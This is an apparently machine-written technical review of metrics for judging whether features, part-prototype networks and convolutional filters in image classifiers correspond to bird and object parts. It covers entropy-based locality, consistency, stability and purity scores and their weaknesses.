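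The study used four species of gull that non-experts find hard to tell apart: California, Herring, Slaty-backed and Western. Participants sorted photographs into groups, ten at a time, with no heatmaps, with one heatmap of the classifier's output per photograph, or with a separate heatmap for each of seven x-features. The explanation network had seven x-features instead of five because it covered all four species at once. The score was purity, the fraction of photographs that match the most common species in their group. Each photograph's species was the one the classifier had predicted, whether or not it was correct.

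Purity was 56% without heatmaps, 62% with one heatmap and 72% with the x-features. In a follow-up with 14 other participants, purity was 57.8% with a single heatmap from DeepLIFT, another attribution method.

Purity is high even for people who guess. If someone sorts ten photographs at random into four groups of two or three, and the four species are equally common, the expected purity is about 58%. Participants without heatmaps therefore probably did no better than chance. One heatmap helped only a little, while the x-features made a clear difference.

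A second task used microscope images of four types of breast cancer cells. Participants scored 75% without heatmaps and 79% with the x-features. They scored 69.6% with one heatmap, which may have made them slightly worse at the task. The difference between x-features and one heatmap was statistically significant for both cells and gulls, but the difference between x-features and no heatmaps on the cells was not.

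Participants also rated the x-features above the other kind of help. Their confidence was a less reliable measure of how much each kind helped. On the gulls, both kinds of heatmap raised confidence by about the same amount, although the x-features improved the sorting much more.

The study is evidence that several separate heatmaps help people predict what a classifier will do. It is only weak evidence about part profiles, because participants didn't see any. They saw heatmaps of individual photographs, along with a number for each x-feature's contribution to the prediction. They had seven pictures per photograph instead of one, so the extra information may have helped them, rather than how confined each heatmap was. Testing locality itself would require giving people the same number of features with different localities and seeing whether the more confined ones help more.

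### Two features with the same profile

Averaging discards how the response varies from image to image. Suppose one feature always has half its heat on the beak and half on the wing, while another has all its heat on the beak in half the images and all on the wing in the rest. Both have the profile (0.5, 0.5) and a locality of 0.693, or two effective parts, even though they look very different in individual images.

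Calculating the entropy of each image first, and then averaging those entropies, separates the two.

| | Split feature | Switching feature |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean profile | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mean entropy of single images | 0.693 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.693 |
| Effective parts in the profile | 2 | 2 |
| Effective parts per image | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number of distinct patterns | 1 | 2 |

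Jost uses the same decomposition for species that live in several habitats. The entropy of the pooled habitats equals the average entropy within a habitat plus a remainder, which measures how much the habitats differ. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product. For features, this means

parts in the profile = parts per image × distinct patterns across images.

The difference is never negative because entropy is concave. It is 0 only if the heat is divided among the parts in the same way in every image. For the equation to hold exactly, both averages must weight the images equally, so each image's part probabilities should be rescaled before averaging.

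The downy woodpecker x-feature is a real example of some switching, with different patterns for males and females. Qi and colleagues found worse locality for females and suggested that the x-feature had taken on other patterns because females lack the red spot. A profile averaged over both sexes would show a feature spread over head and body, but not that the pattern depends on sex.

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), which trains convolutional filters to respond to single parts, assumes that a pattern repeated over several regions of an object is more likely to be a texture than a part. Its training method therefore discourages filters from responding to several regions of the same image, as well as from responding to several object categories. By the same reasoning, the split feature might respond to a colour or texture that the beak and wing share.

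Locality is easier to interpret when reported with either the mean single-image entropy or the difference between the two. Their ratio would be misleading. Suppose a feature is spread evenly over eight categories in half the images and over eight other categories in the rest. Its mean single-image entropy is ln 8 = 2.08, and its profile's entropy is ln 16 = 2.77. The ratio is 0.75, which suggests fairly consistent behavior even though the two halves have no category in common. The difference is ln 2 = 0.693, which correctly indicates two distinct patterns. Jost found the same problem in ecology, where ratios can make two habitats with no species in common look 85% similar.

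Blur can raise the second number. If the heatmap is coarse, a feature that responds only to the beak may have heat on the forehead and throat in every image, which raises its single-image entropy. A large value can mean that the feature responds to several parts at once or that the heatmap can't separate them.

### Which images count, and how much

Qi and colleagues calculated each x-feature's locality on images of the species it helps to explain. That makes sense because each x-feature belongs to one species. A filter in the classifier isn't tied to one species, so its profile depends on which birds are included in the average. For example, a filter that responds to long beaks might have a profile dominated by the beak on hummingbirds and a much flatter one on sparrows.

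Within the chosen set, the plain average gives every image the same weight. Because each heatmap sums to 1, an image that barely activates the feature counts as much as one that activates it strongly. The alternative is to multiply each image's part probabilities by the feature's activation aₘ in that image:

S̄(part) = Σₘ aₘ · P(part | feature, image m) / Σₘ aₘ.

This kind of weighting is common for sparse autoencoders. *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) uses it with image categories instead of parts. For each latent, it adds up the activations on images of each category, turns the sums into shares and calculates their entropy, which is 0 if all the images have the same label. Klotz and colleagues describe a "monosemanticity score" that also uses activations as weights. It measures the similarity between images that strongly activate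 a latent.

The choice can change the profile greatly. For example, a feature might have an activation of 10 on 20 images, with all its heat on the beak, and an activation of 0.5 on another 80, with its heat spread evenly over the belly, back, wing and tail.

| | Beak | Each of the other four parts | Effective parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image counts equally | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Images weighted by activation | 0.83 | 0.04 | 2.0 |

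Weighting the images equally makes the feature seem to have no preference, while weighting them by activation makes it look like a beak feature with some noise. The unweighted profile describes where the heat is in a typical image, and the weighted one describes where most of the feature's total activation comes from. The weighted profile is usually more relevant for explaining the network's predictions, since weak activations tend to have little influence on the output.

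But weighting has some of the same problem as looking at only the top images. In this example, the 20 strongest images get 83% of the weight, and the effective sample size, (Σ aₘ)² / Σ aₘ², is about 29 images instead of 100. Researchers can compare the weighted and unweighted profiles to check whether the feature's weak responses fall on the same parts as its strong ones.

### Hidden parts, and parts with several labels

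Suppose a feature divides its heat equally between the beak and the legs when the legs are visible, and puts it all on the beak when they aren't. If the legs are visible in 60 of 100 photographs, the average over all images is 0.3 for the legs and 0.7 for the beak. Averaging each part only over the images that show it gives 0.5 and 0.7, or 0.42 and 0.58 after rescaling. The legs' lower share is partly due to how often the photographs show them.

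Hidden legs also make the feature appear to switch between parts. The profile's entropy is 0.61, the mean single-image entropy is 0.42, and the difference of 0.19 comes entirely from the photographs where the legs are hidden.

Some evaluations exclude hidden parts. *DisParQ* (2026) uses a pretrained vision model to learn parts without labels. To measure how well these parts agree with the labelled ones, it divides each CUB image into a grid and uses only the cells that contain a visible labelled point. This avoids penalizing the method for a hidden leg, but it also ignores most of the bird's surface.

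Left and right labels cause a similar problem. If half the birds in a set face left and half face right, a feature that always responds to the visible eye has a profile of 0.5 on each eye, like a switching feature. Merging the two labels before calculating the entropy corrects this.

*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) merges more points, grouping CUB's 15 into seven regions (back, belly, breast, head, leg, tail and wing) to evaluate the parts that a network discovers. With these regions plus context, the feature that responds evenly to the whole head would have one effective part instead of six. The highest possible locality would drop to ln 8 = 2.08, below the plain network's 2.44, so scores based on different groupings can't be compared.

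A less drastic option is to keep all the labels but treat some of them as similar. Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, developed such a measure because ordinary diversity scores treat six species of barnacle as just as diverse as six completely different animals. Each pair of categories gets a similarity Z between 0 and 1. For each category i, they calculate the total share of similar categories, (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼpⱼ, where p is the list of shares. They then use this total in place of the category's own share inside the logarithm. The effective number becomes

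D = exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln (Zp)ᵢ).

If every pair of head points has a similarity of 0.8, an even response over six of them gives (Zp)ᵢ = 1/6 + (5/6) × 0.8 = 0.83 and an effective number of 1.2. With similarities of 0, the effective number would be 6. The similarities are hard to choose. Leinster and Cobbold suggest computing similarity from distance as exp(−u · distance), where u is a constant. For parts, one could use the distance between labelled points and set u according to how blurry the heatmaps are.

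### Correcting for the size of parts

Large parts collect more heat than small ones even if a feature responds equally everywhere, and averaging over images doesn't remove this bias. One remedy is to compare average heat per pixel instead of total heat. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) does this for CUB-style labelled points. It draws a circle around each point, whose radius depends on the object's size, and divides the mean heat inside the circles by the mean heat on the rest of the object. A ratio above 1 means the heat concentrates around the labelled points. The paper also uses an outline of the object to report the fraction of heat on the background. This measure is stricter than Qi and colleagues' context category, which doesn't include background inside the bounding box.

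That ratio covers all the labelled points together. For a single part, the equivalent is the part's share of the heat divided by its share of the object's area. The order of averaging matters again, because a part's size varies between photographs. Suppose a folded wing covers 10% of one bird and gets 20% of the heat, and a spread wing covers 50% of another and gets 50%. The ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. Averaging the shares first gives 35% of the heat for 30% of the area, a ratio of about 1.17. The average of ratios is sensitive to images in which the part is tiny, because a few pixels of misplaced heat can produce a huge value. Averaging the shares first is steadier but gives more weight to images in which the part is large.

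Corrected values no longer add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the response. It is often simpler to keep the original profile and compare it with the baseline from uniform heatmaps. If the baseline has an effective number of 8, a feature with 7 is hardly confined to particular parts.

### How many images are enough

CUB has about 60 photographs per species. Qi and colleagues used 50 to train each explanation network, which left 8 to 10 for testing. A profile based only on test images therefore averages very few heatmaps.

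The number of images needed depends on the feature. The split feature has the same part probabilities in every image, so one image is enough. For the switching feature, each image is equally likely to fall on either of two parts. With nine images, the beak's share has a standard error of 0.17. In about 18% of such samples, at least seven of the nine images fall on the same part, which gives a profile of 0.78 and 0.22 or more lopsided. When that part is the beak, the feature could easily be mistaken for a beak feature that occasionally responds to the other part.

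Small samples also bias the entropy downwards. For the switching feature, the true entropy is 0.693, but the average estimate over all possible samples of nine images is 0.634. The bias gets worse with more parts. A feature whose response falls entirely on one of 16 categories, chosen at random for each image, has a true effective number of 16, but an estimate from nine images cannot exceed 9.

Averaging over many features reduces the random error but not the bias. The bias can distort a ranking even when every method uses the same images, because features that switch between parts look more confined than they are, while features that split their heat evenly in every image get the correct score. Adding the 50 training images would shrink the bias considerably, but the explanation network was fitted to those images and might behave differently on them. Researchers can estimate the random error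 by resampling the images with replacement many times and recalculating the profile each time.

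## Does a feature stay on the same part from image to image?

A feature that switches between the beak and the wing can have the same part profile as one that always covers both. In part-prototype networks, this difference determines whether an explanation makes sense. ProtoPNet (Chen et al.) explains a prediction by matching a region of the new photograph to a prototype from a training photograph. If the prototype falls on the head in one photograph and on the belly in the other, the explanation is wrong because it matches a head to a belly.

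ProtoPNet's training does little to prevent this. It pushes the network to match some region of each training image to at least one of its species' prototypes, whatever part that region shows. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with clip art of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. A network could classify every picture correctly with a single prototype that responds to both suns and dogs, but that prototype wouldn't stand for anything people have a name for.

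Huang and colleagues objected that earlier work had used only a few pictures to support the claim that each prototype corresponds to one part. They proposed two scores that test this claim against CUB's part labels.

### The consistency score

The procedure for one prototype has three steps.

1. In each test image of the prototype's species, apply the window method described earlier: centre a window of 72 by 72 pixels on the peak of the activation map, and record 1 for each of CUB's 15 parts whose labelled point is inside and 0 for the others.
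2. Average these values over the images.
3. Call the prototype consistent if the average for at least one part is 0.8 or more.

In symbols, with o(part, x) for the value recorded in image x and N for the number of test images of the species,

a(part) = (1/N) · Σₓ o(part, x).

The consistency score of a network is the fraction of its prototypes for which the largest a(part) is at least 0.8.

The list of averages is a kind of part profile, but its entries are frequencies instead of shares, so they don't have to sum to 1. Suppose that, across ten images, a prototype's window contains the beak in all ten, the forehead in nine, the crown in seven, and each eye in five. The entries are 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 3.6. A prototype that always peaks on the sky has a profile of zeros, because there is no context category.

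Each image contributes only a zero or a one for each part, so the score can detect a prototype that switches between parts. A prototype that peaks on the beak in half the images and on a distant wing in the other half gets 0.5 for each and fails. But the score doesn't measure how far the response spreads, because it uses only the highest peak. A prototype also passes if its window always contains both the belly and a wing. A prototype is therefore "consistent" if some part is reliably near its peak, even if it also responds to other parts.

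Huang and colleagues show pictures of two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One stays on the head, and its highest entry is 0.97. The other moves between the wing, the belly and the feet.

### The stability score

The stability score measures whether a prototype stays in place when the image barely changes. Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each test image, repeat the first step, and check whether all 15 values are the same as before. The score is the fraction of images that pass, averaged over the M prototypes:

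stability = (1/M) · Σⱼ (fraction of images x in which oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + noise)).

They also tried adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs specifically to disturb the activation maps, and reached similar conclusions.

Requiring all 15 values to match is strict for prototypes on the head, where the labels are crowded. A small shift can push one of several points out of the window, and the image then fails even though the prototype is still on the head. But a window on empty background contains no points before or after the noise, so the image passes. High stability is therefore evidence that a prototype represents a part only if its consistency is also high.

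### The benchmark on birds

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and four of its successors on CUB. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool shares them between species. Deformable ProtoPNet divides each prototype into pieces that can shift relative to each other, and TesNet adds training terms that organise the prototypes' vectors geometrically. They tested each method with five backbones, standard convolutional networks that turn the photograph into a grid of vectors. The table shows consistency scores in percent.

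| Network | ResNet34 | ResNet152 | VGG19 | DenseNet121 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 21.5 | 18.8 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 24.9 | 21.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 44.2 | 40.6 | 61.4 | 46.7 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 48.6 | 46.8 | 63.1 | 62.2 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 70.6 | 62.1 | 56.5 | 68.1 | 72.0 |

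On every backbone, at least two thirds of the original ProtoPNet's prototypes failed. Its stability was 54% to 60%, so noise changed the recorded parts in at least 40% of cases.

One of the two new components in the improved network (bottom row) changes how prototypes affect the prediction. In ProtoPNet, a strong match with one species' prototype counts against every other species. A prototype for the wing of a chipping sparrow therefore has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, which can make it respond to something other than the wing. In the new network, each prototype counts only towards its own species.

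The other component addresses the loss of spatial information in deep layers. For each pair of positions, it compares their similarity in an early layer with their similarity in a deep one, and penalises large differences so that the deep layer keeps more of the image's layout.

On ResNet34, these components raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5% and then to 70.6%. A different similarity function, a penalty that pushes prototypes of the same species apart, and other training settings had already raised it from 15.1% to 52.9%. Much of ProtoPNet's inconsistency was therefore due to details of its training, not to the idea of prototypes.

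### Consistency and accuracy

For a given backbone, the more accurate networks in the benchmark were generally also more consistent. Within ProtoPNet, Huang and colleagues found that species with a larger fraction of consistent prototypes had higher accuracy, and that consistency rose along with accuracy during training. They argue that consistency should help accuracy because a network that compares heads with stomachs will make mistakes.

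The correlations don't establish that. Training improves many things at once, and the competing networks differ in several components. A species usually photographed in a clear side view may be easy both to recognise and to match part by part. The pattern also doesn't hold across backbones. ProtoPNet was most consistent on VGG19, where its accuracy was 78.0%, and least consistent on ResNet34, where it was 79.2%. The accuracies may also be slightly too high, because ProtoPNet's published code uses test-set accuracy to guide training, as Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*.

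Removing components from a network gives better evidence. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, removed the two mechanisms that make their prototypes respond to separate, small regions. Consistency on CUB fell from 50.5% to 40.3%, but accuracy fell only from 85.6% to 85.0%. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, removed a training term that encourages the network to assign the same patch to the same prototype in two altered versions of an image. Consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.41, while accuracy rose slightly, from 95.8% to 96.2%. A network can therefore lose much of its consistency with little change in accuracy, so measuring accuracy can't replace measuring consistency.

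### Objections to the window, the threshold and the labels

Carmichael and colleagues use the consistency score but call the window size and the 0.8 threshold arbitrary. The window is 72 pixels wide for every network, whether a prototype responds to a small spot or to most of the bird. To compare their network with others, they had to use windows of this size instead of the regions it identifies.

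The position of the window also affects the consistency score. Enlarging the activation map assumes that a cell in the top left of the grid describes the top left of the image, which a network's architecture doesn't guarantee. Carmichael and colleagues instead work out each cell's receptive field and place the window there. For one network with a VGG16 backbone, this raised consistency from 44.1% to 69.5% without any change to the prototypes. With ResNet50, it lowered consistency from 53.5% to 47.9%. Neither method shows that the network uses only what is inside the window.

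They also changed the scoring rules to merge left and right parts and to ignore images in which a part is hidden. If the leg is visible in 21 of 30 images, a leg prototype can score at most 0.7 under the original rules and 1.0 under the new ones. Both changes are reasonable, but they can only raise the score. The photographs also aren't cropped around the bird, so the window covers more of its body. The paper's table nevertheless places these results beside scores from Huang and colleagues.

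The threshold also means that a small shift in one image can change whether a prototype counts as consistent. CUB's standard split has about 30 test photographs per species. Suppose a prototype's window contains the beak in 24 of 30 images and every other part in fewer. Its highest entry is 0.80, so it is consistent. If the peak moves slightly in one image and the beak falls outside the window, the entry drops to 23/30 = 0.77, and the prototype is inconsistent.

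Chance alone can cause this change. If each image independently has an 80% chance of a hit, the prototype passes in about 61% of samples of 30 images. If the chance is 75%, it still passes in about 35% of samples.

For this reason, Carmichael and colleagues prefer a soft score that averages the prototypes' highest entries without using a threshold. The table applies both scores to invented networks with ten prototypes each.

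| Images with the best part in the window, out of 30 | Consistency score | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 for every prototype | 100% | 0.80 |
| 23 for every prototype | 0% | 0.77 |
| 21 for every prototype | 0% | 0.70 |
| 30 for five prototypes, 12 for the other five | 50% | 0.70 |

The networks in the top two rows are nearly identical, but their consistency scores are as far apart as possible. A less extreme version of this could occur in real networks. Carmichael and colleagues report that most of the soft scores they computed were between 0.6 and 0.8. If many individual prototypes are also in that range, small changes could move many of them across the threshold.

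The soft score has its own problem. It can't distinguish ten mediocre prototypes from five perfect ones and five poor ones, as the bottom two rows show. Publishing the distribution of the highest entries would avoid both problems.

A soft score doesn't help with missing labels. CUB labels only bird parts, but prototypes also respond to water, branches and people's hands. A prototype that always responds to the branch under the bird's feet would probably have a leg point in its window and count as a consistent leg prototype. A prototype that reliably responds to open water would count as inconsistent.

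Turbé and colleagues avoided this problem on CUB with a user study of 77 prototypes. They took 50 images for each prototype and found the most common category, which didn't have to be a bird part. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fell in one category. One prototype responded mostly to humans, and another to text in the photographs, such as signatures.

The consistency score also evaluates each prototype separately, so a network could score 100% even if all ten prototypes for a species respond to the head. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports that prototypes usually focus on the same concepts. It proposes two more scores, which measure how distinct a network's prototypes are and how comprehensive its explanations are.

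### Purity

Nauta and colleagues use a different measure, called purity. For each prototype, they take the ten images that match it best and cut out a 32-by-32-pixel patch from each at the match. They then count how many of these patches contain the labelled point of each part. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) explains that a part found in eight of the ten patches scores 0.8, and that the prototype's purity is its highest part score. The network's purity is the average over its prototypes.

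The patch is the size of one cell of ProtoPNet's grid, about a fifth of the area of the 72-pixel window. Nauta and colleagues also merge left and right parts, which leaves 12 (*Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, 2023).

| Network and backbone | Purity on training images | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool, ResNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| ProtoPShare, ResNet | 0.43 | 0.43 |
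| ProtoPNet, ResNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.92 | 0.93 |

ProtoTree's purity is close to chance. By a rough calculation, patches at random positions would score about 0.1, because the measure uses whichever of the 12 parts scores highest.

PIP-Net's training explains some of its lead. It creates two altered versions of each image, for example with different colours, and encourages the network to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both. This favours prototypes that represent one visual pattern over those that combine different ones, such as suns and dogs. Changing the backbone from ResNet to the newer ConvNeXt raised purity further, from 0.63 to 0.92, a larger gain than PIP-Net's lead over ProtoPNet on ResNet. With ConvNeXt, PIP-Net's prototypes had a purity of 0.61 even before the network learned to classify birds.

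Purity needs no threshold, but it depends on the ten best images, which give little information about a feature's weaker responses. According to the supplement, some rare prototypes have fewer than ten similar patches, so worse matches fill the remaining places. Like consistency, purity penalises understandable prototypes that don't correspond to a part, such as Nauta and colleagues' examples of "anything bright blue" and tree leaves.

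They used a broader measure on PartImageNet, where parts are labeled with outlines instead of points. They included every patch where a prototype's score exceeded 0.5 and found that, on average, 92% of a prototype's patches overlapped the same part. This measure isn't limited to ten images, but it is lenient in another way, because a patch only needs to overlap a part and PartImageNet's parts are large.

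Researchers still use purity, for example in *ProtoQuant* (2026), but published values for the same network can differ. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives PIP-Net with ConvNeXt a purity of 0.84 instead of 0.92. The lower value may cover only ten prototypes, which the researchers selected because the prototypes seemed to mix concepts, such as heads and wings. Splitting these prototypes raised purity to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

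### Consistency with exact part masks

CUB marks each part with only a point, so both consistency and purity rely on boxes of a fixed size. Turbé and colleagues avoided the boxes by adapting the consistency and stability scores to FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds by Hesse and colleagues that has exact masks for five parts: the beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings.

At each position in the image, they multiply how strongly the network assigns that position to a prototype by the prototype's contribution to the predicted class. If the product exceeds 0.1 anywhere inside a part's mask, they record a 1 for that part. The rest of the calculation follows Huang and colleagues, except that it covers all classes, because prototypes in newer networks often belong to more than one.

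PIP-Net had a perfect consistency score of 1.00. Turbé and colleagues' own network, ProtoFM, scored 0.65, and the older ST-ProtoPNet scored 0.55. ProtoViT, which has a vision transformer backbone, scored 0.00. Stability was at least 0.98 for all four, so it hardly distinguished between them.

Exact masks remove the arbitrary window, but the new rule has an arbitrary threshold of 0.1. A prototype that covers the whole bird can exceed it in every mask and count as perfectly consistent. The rule may also give too low a score to networks that spread a prediction over many prototypes. ProtoViT used 504 prototypes per prediction on average, compared with two for PIP-Net. If each contributes very little, the product may rarely reach 0.1, leaving the prototype with no recorded part. That would produce ProtoViT's combination of zero consistency and high stability. Turbé and colleagues explain it differently,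 saying that ProtoViT's prototypes often move between parts. The two scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

PIP-Net got a perfect score for keeping its prototypes on the same parts from image to image, but it scored 0.00 on a FunnyBirds test of whether explanations identify the parts that distinguish one class from another.

### The 2026 comparison

Carretero and colleagues evaluated OPAL on CUB with the original scores. In OPAL, the prototypes compete at every position of the grid, so when one responds strongly, the others can respond only weakly there. The table gives their comparison in percent.

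| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

OPAL is second on both scores, but only among these seven networks. The results for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match Huang and colleagues' figures for ResNet152. The table omits Huang and colleagues' own improved network, which reached 62.1% on that backbone. OPAL and LucidPPN use ConvNeXt, so some of their advantage over the older networks may come from the backbone.

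PIP-Net's consistency of 49.8% is low for a network with a purity of 0.92, but the two measures use different images. Purity uses a prototype's ten best matches, while the consistency procedure places a window at the prototype's highest value in every test image of a species, even if that value is close to zero. PIP-Net's prototypes are often absent from an image by design, and the position of the highest value then means little. The 0.8 threshold may lower the result further.

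LucidPPN's lead has a more specific explanation. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, first train a separate network, PDiscoNet, which divides birds into regions using only species names. They then train each species' prototypes to match these regions, so that the first prototype of every species follows the first region, the second prototype follows the second region, and so on. The loss term compares each prototype's activation map with the mask of its region, position by position:

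L = (1/K) · Σₖ BCE(Zₖ, Tₖ).

Here K is the number of regions, Zₖ is the activation map of the k-th prototype of the correct species, and Tₖ is the mask of the k-th region. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for mismatches, averaged over all positions.

LucidPPN therefore trains directly for something close to what the consistency score measures. Carretero and colleagues suggest that its lead may partly come from these masks. Using them is legitimate, because PDiscoNet never uses CUB's part labels, and a prototype deliberately tied to a region can still be useful in an explanation. But the 71.2% is weak evidence that prototypes come to match parts without being trained to. Training LucidPPN without this loss term would show how much of its consistency comes from the masks.

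## How many convolutional filters detect parts, and how many parts are detected?

Part-prototype networks are trained to have readable features. An older question is whether ordinary convolutional networks, trained only to name objects or scenes, develop part detectors on their own. Researchers studied this mainly between 2014 and 2020, using networks such as AlexNet and VGG16 that are now outdated. Their work still matters because later studies adopted its measures and because its findings disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study defined a detection and how much it helped the filters detect parts.

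### Turning a filter into a part detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took 105 parts of 16 object classes from PASCAL-Part, merging fine-grained labels, such as the front-left and back-left wheels of a car, and dropping parts that were tiny or rare. Their main network was a version of AlexNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects. They tested every filter as a detector of every part in four steps.

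1. Take each local peak of the filter's activation map, however weak, and draw a box around its receptive field. The activation is the box's score.
2. Correct the box by regression. A linear formula predicts the part's position, width and height from the location of the peak and the nine activations in and around it. Each pair of filter and part has its own formula, fitted to the labelled boxes.
3. Count the box as a hit if its intersection over union with a labelled box is at least 0.4. This is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of equal size pass if they share at least 57% of their area.
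4. Summarise hits and misses as average precision.

Average precision is computed by ranking all the boxes by score. The precision at each hit is the fraction of boxes down to that rank that are hits. Average precision is the mean of these values over all labelled instances of the part, with each missed instance counted as zero.

The test was designed to favour the network. It used only crops of the object containing the part, so a filter was not penalized for firing on other objects or distant background. The crops also came from photographs the network had already trained on. The table shows average precision in percent, averaged over the 105 parts, for AlexNet's five convolutional layers.

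| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single filter for each part | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| Best combination found | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| All filters together | 5.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 |

Scores rise with depth and also depend on the training task. The fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes scored 18.1 with combinations, compared with 23.2 for one trained to classify objects. VGG16, trained for object detection, scored 26.1.

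### Why 34 parts pass one test and 71 pass another

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as detected if the best combination of fifth-layer filters exceeded 30% average precision for it, and 34 of the 105 parts met this threshold. They counted a part as covered if a combination found more than half of its instances, regardless of how often it fired elsewhere, and 71 parts qualified.

Two hypothetical detectors, run on images containing ten heads, show how the rules can give different results. Detector A produces four boxes, all hits. Detector B produces 40 boxes, and every fifth one in the ranking is a hit.

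| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits / boxes (precision) | 4/4 = 100% | 8/40 = 20% |
| Hits / heads (recall) | 4/10 = 40% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Average precision | 4 × 1.0 / 10 = 40% | 8 × 0.2 / 10 = 16% |
| Above 30% average precision? | yes | no |
| Above 50% recall? | no | yes |

At least 37 of the 71 covered parts must have filters like detector B, which finds most instances of its part but also fires in many other places. A network could still use such filters, because later layers can combine several unreliable signals. But one of these filters firing is not enough to conclude that the part is there.

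The 30% threshold is a matter of choice, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call it generous. They publish individual scores for 27 of the parts, so readers can try other thresholds on those.

| Average precision required | Parts detected by a single layer-1 filter | By a single layer-5 filter | By a combination in layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 40% | 3 | 6 | 8 |
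| 50% | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Raising the detection threshold from 20% to 50% cuts the number of detected parts by more than half. The six parts still detected at 50% are the bicycle's wheel, the bottle's body, the heads of cats and people, and the torsos of cows and horses. Each can be detected by a single filter, so combining filters mainly helps with parts that score in the middle of the range.

### How much of the score comes from the regression

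The best single filters in layer 5 average 19.0 with box correction and 6.1 without it. It makes sense to correct the boxes because a layer 5 receptive field is far too large to fit a cat's ear tightly, even if the filter responds only to ears.

But the correction can also give high part-detection scores to filters that respond only to small, simple patterns such as edges and colours. The best first-layer filters score 73.0 for bottle bodies, 48.7 for horse torsos and 43.1 for cow torsos. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the regression enlarges these filters' tiny boxes, and that first-layer filters score zero on the torsos without it.

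The formula takes the peak's location in the crop as an input, and a torso fills much of the crop and has a fairly predictable position. The regression can therefore learn to predict a large box near the middle, almost regardless of what activated the filter. Three of the ten parts that pass the 30% threshold in layer 5 already pass it in layer 1, so passing is weak evidence that a filter detects those parts. Repeating the test with peaks at random positions would show how well the regression does without information from the filter.

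This may also be one reason filters detect large parts better. Average precision has a correlation of 0.7 with a part's size relative to the object. A combination of filters reaches an average precision of 72.3 for horse torsos and only 6.6 for horse ears.

Another explanation from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues is that networks learn the parts they need for classifying objects. They blacked out each part in turn and recorded how far the score for the object's class fell. This fall has a correlation of 0.65 with average precision. However, blacking out a larger part also removes more of the image, and the fall has a correlation of 0.87 with part size. The three correlations imply that holding size constant would reduce the 0.65 to about 0.1. Bicycle wheels and people's heads are better evidence for the explanation, because they have an average precision of around 60 despite covering only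 about 20% of the object.

### Combinations of filters and shared filters

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find good combinations of filters. Each candidate is a list of ones and zeros showing which filters in the layer are included, and its fitness is the average precision of the included filters' pooled boxes. The algorithm starts with 200 candidates and selects, recombines and randomly alters them for 100 generations.

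The resulting combinations in layer 5 have 19 filters on average. Taking the same number of individually best filters gives a mean of only 18.8, slightly worse than the single best filter, because these filters tend to detect the same instances and add their own false alarms. The algorithm picks filters that complement each other, for example ones that detect wheels of different sizes. Some parts don't need a combination, such as people's heads, for which a single filter scores 58.2 and the algorithm found no better combination.

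Some filters appear in the combinations for several object classes. One group detects wheels on both cars and bicycles, so these filters seem to detect a general part. But another filter responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in those of cows and paws in those of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to some pattern people aren't aware of. Within any one class, this filter would appear to detect a single part, so you would have to compare classes to see that it responds to different ones.

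Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, studied combinations of filters by learning, for each concept, a weight for every filter in a layer. At each position, they added up the weights of the filters that were strongly active there and used the sum to predict whether the position belonged to the concept. In AlexNet's fifth layer, these weighted sums matched or beat the best single filter for 76% of concepts. Performance on parts was best with eight filters and declined with more. However, they found that learning the weights became unstable for small regions, so we can't conclude that the network uses exactly eight.

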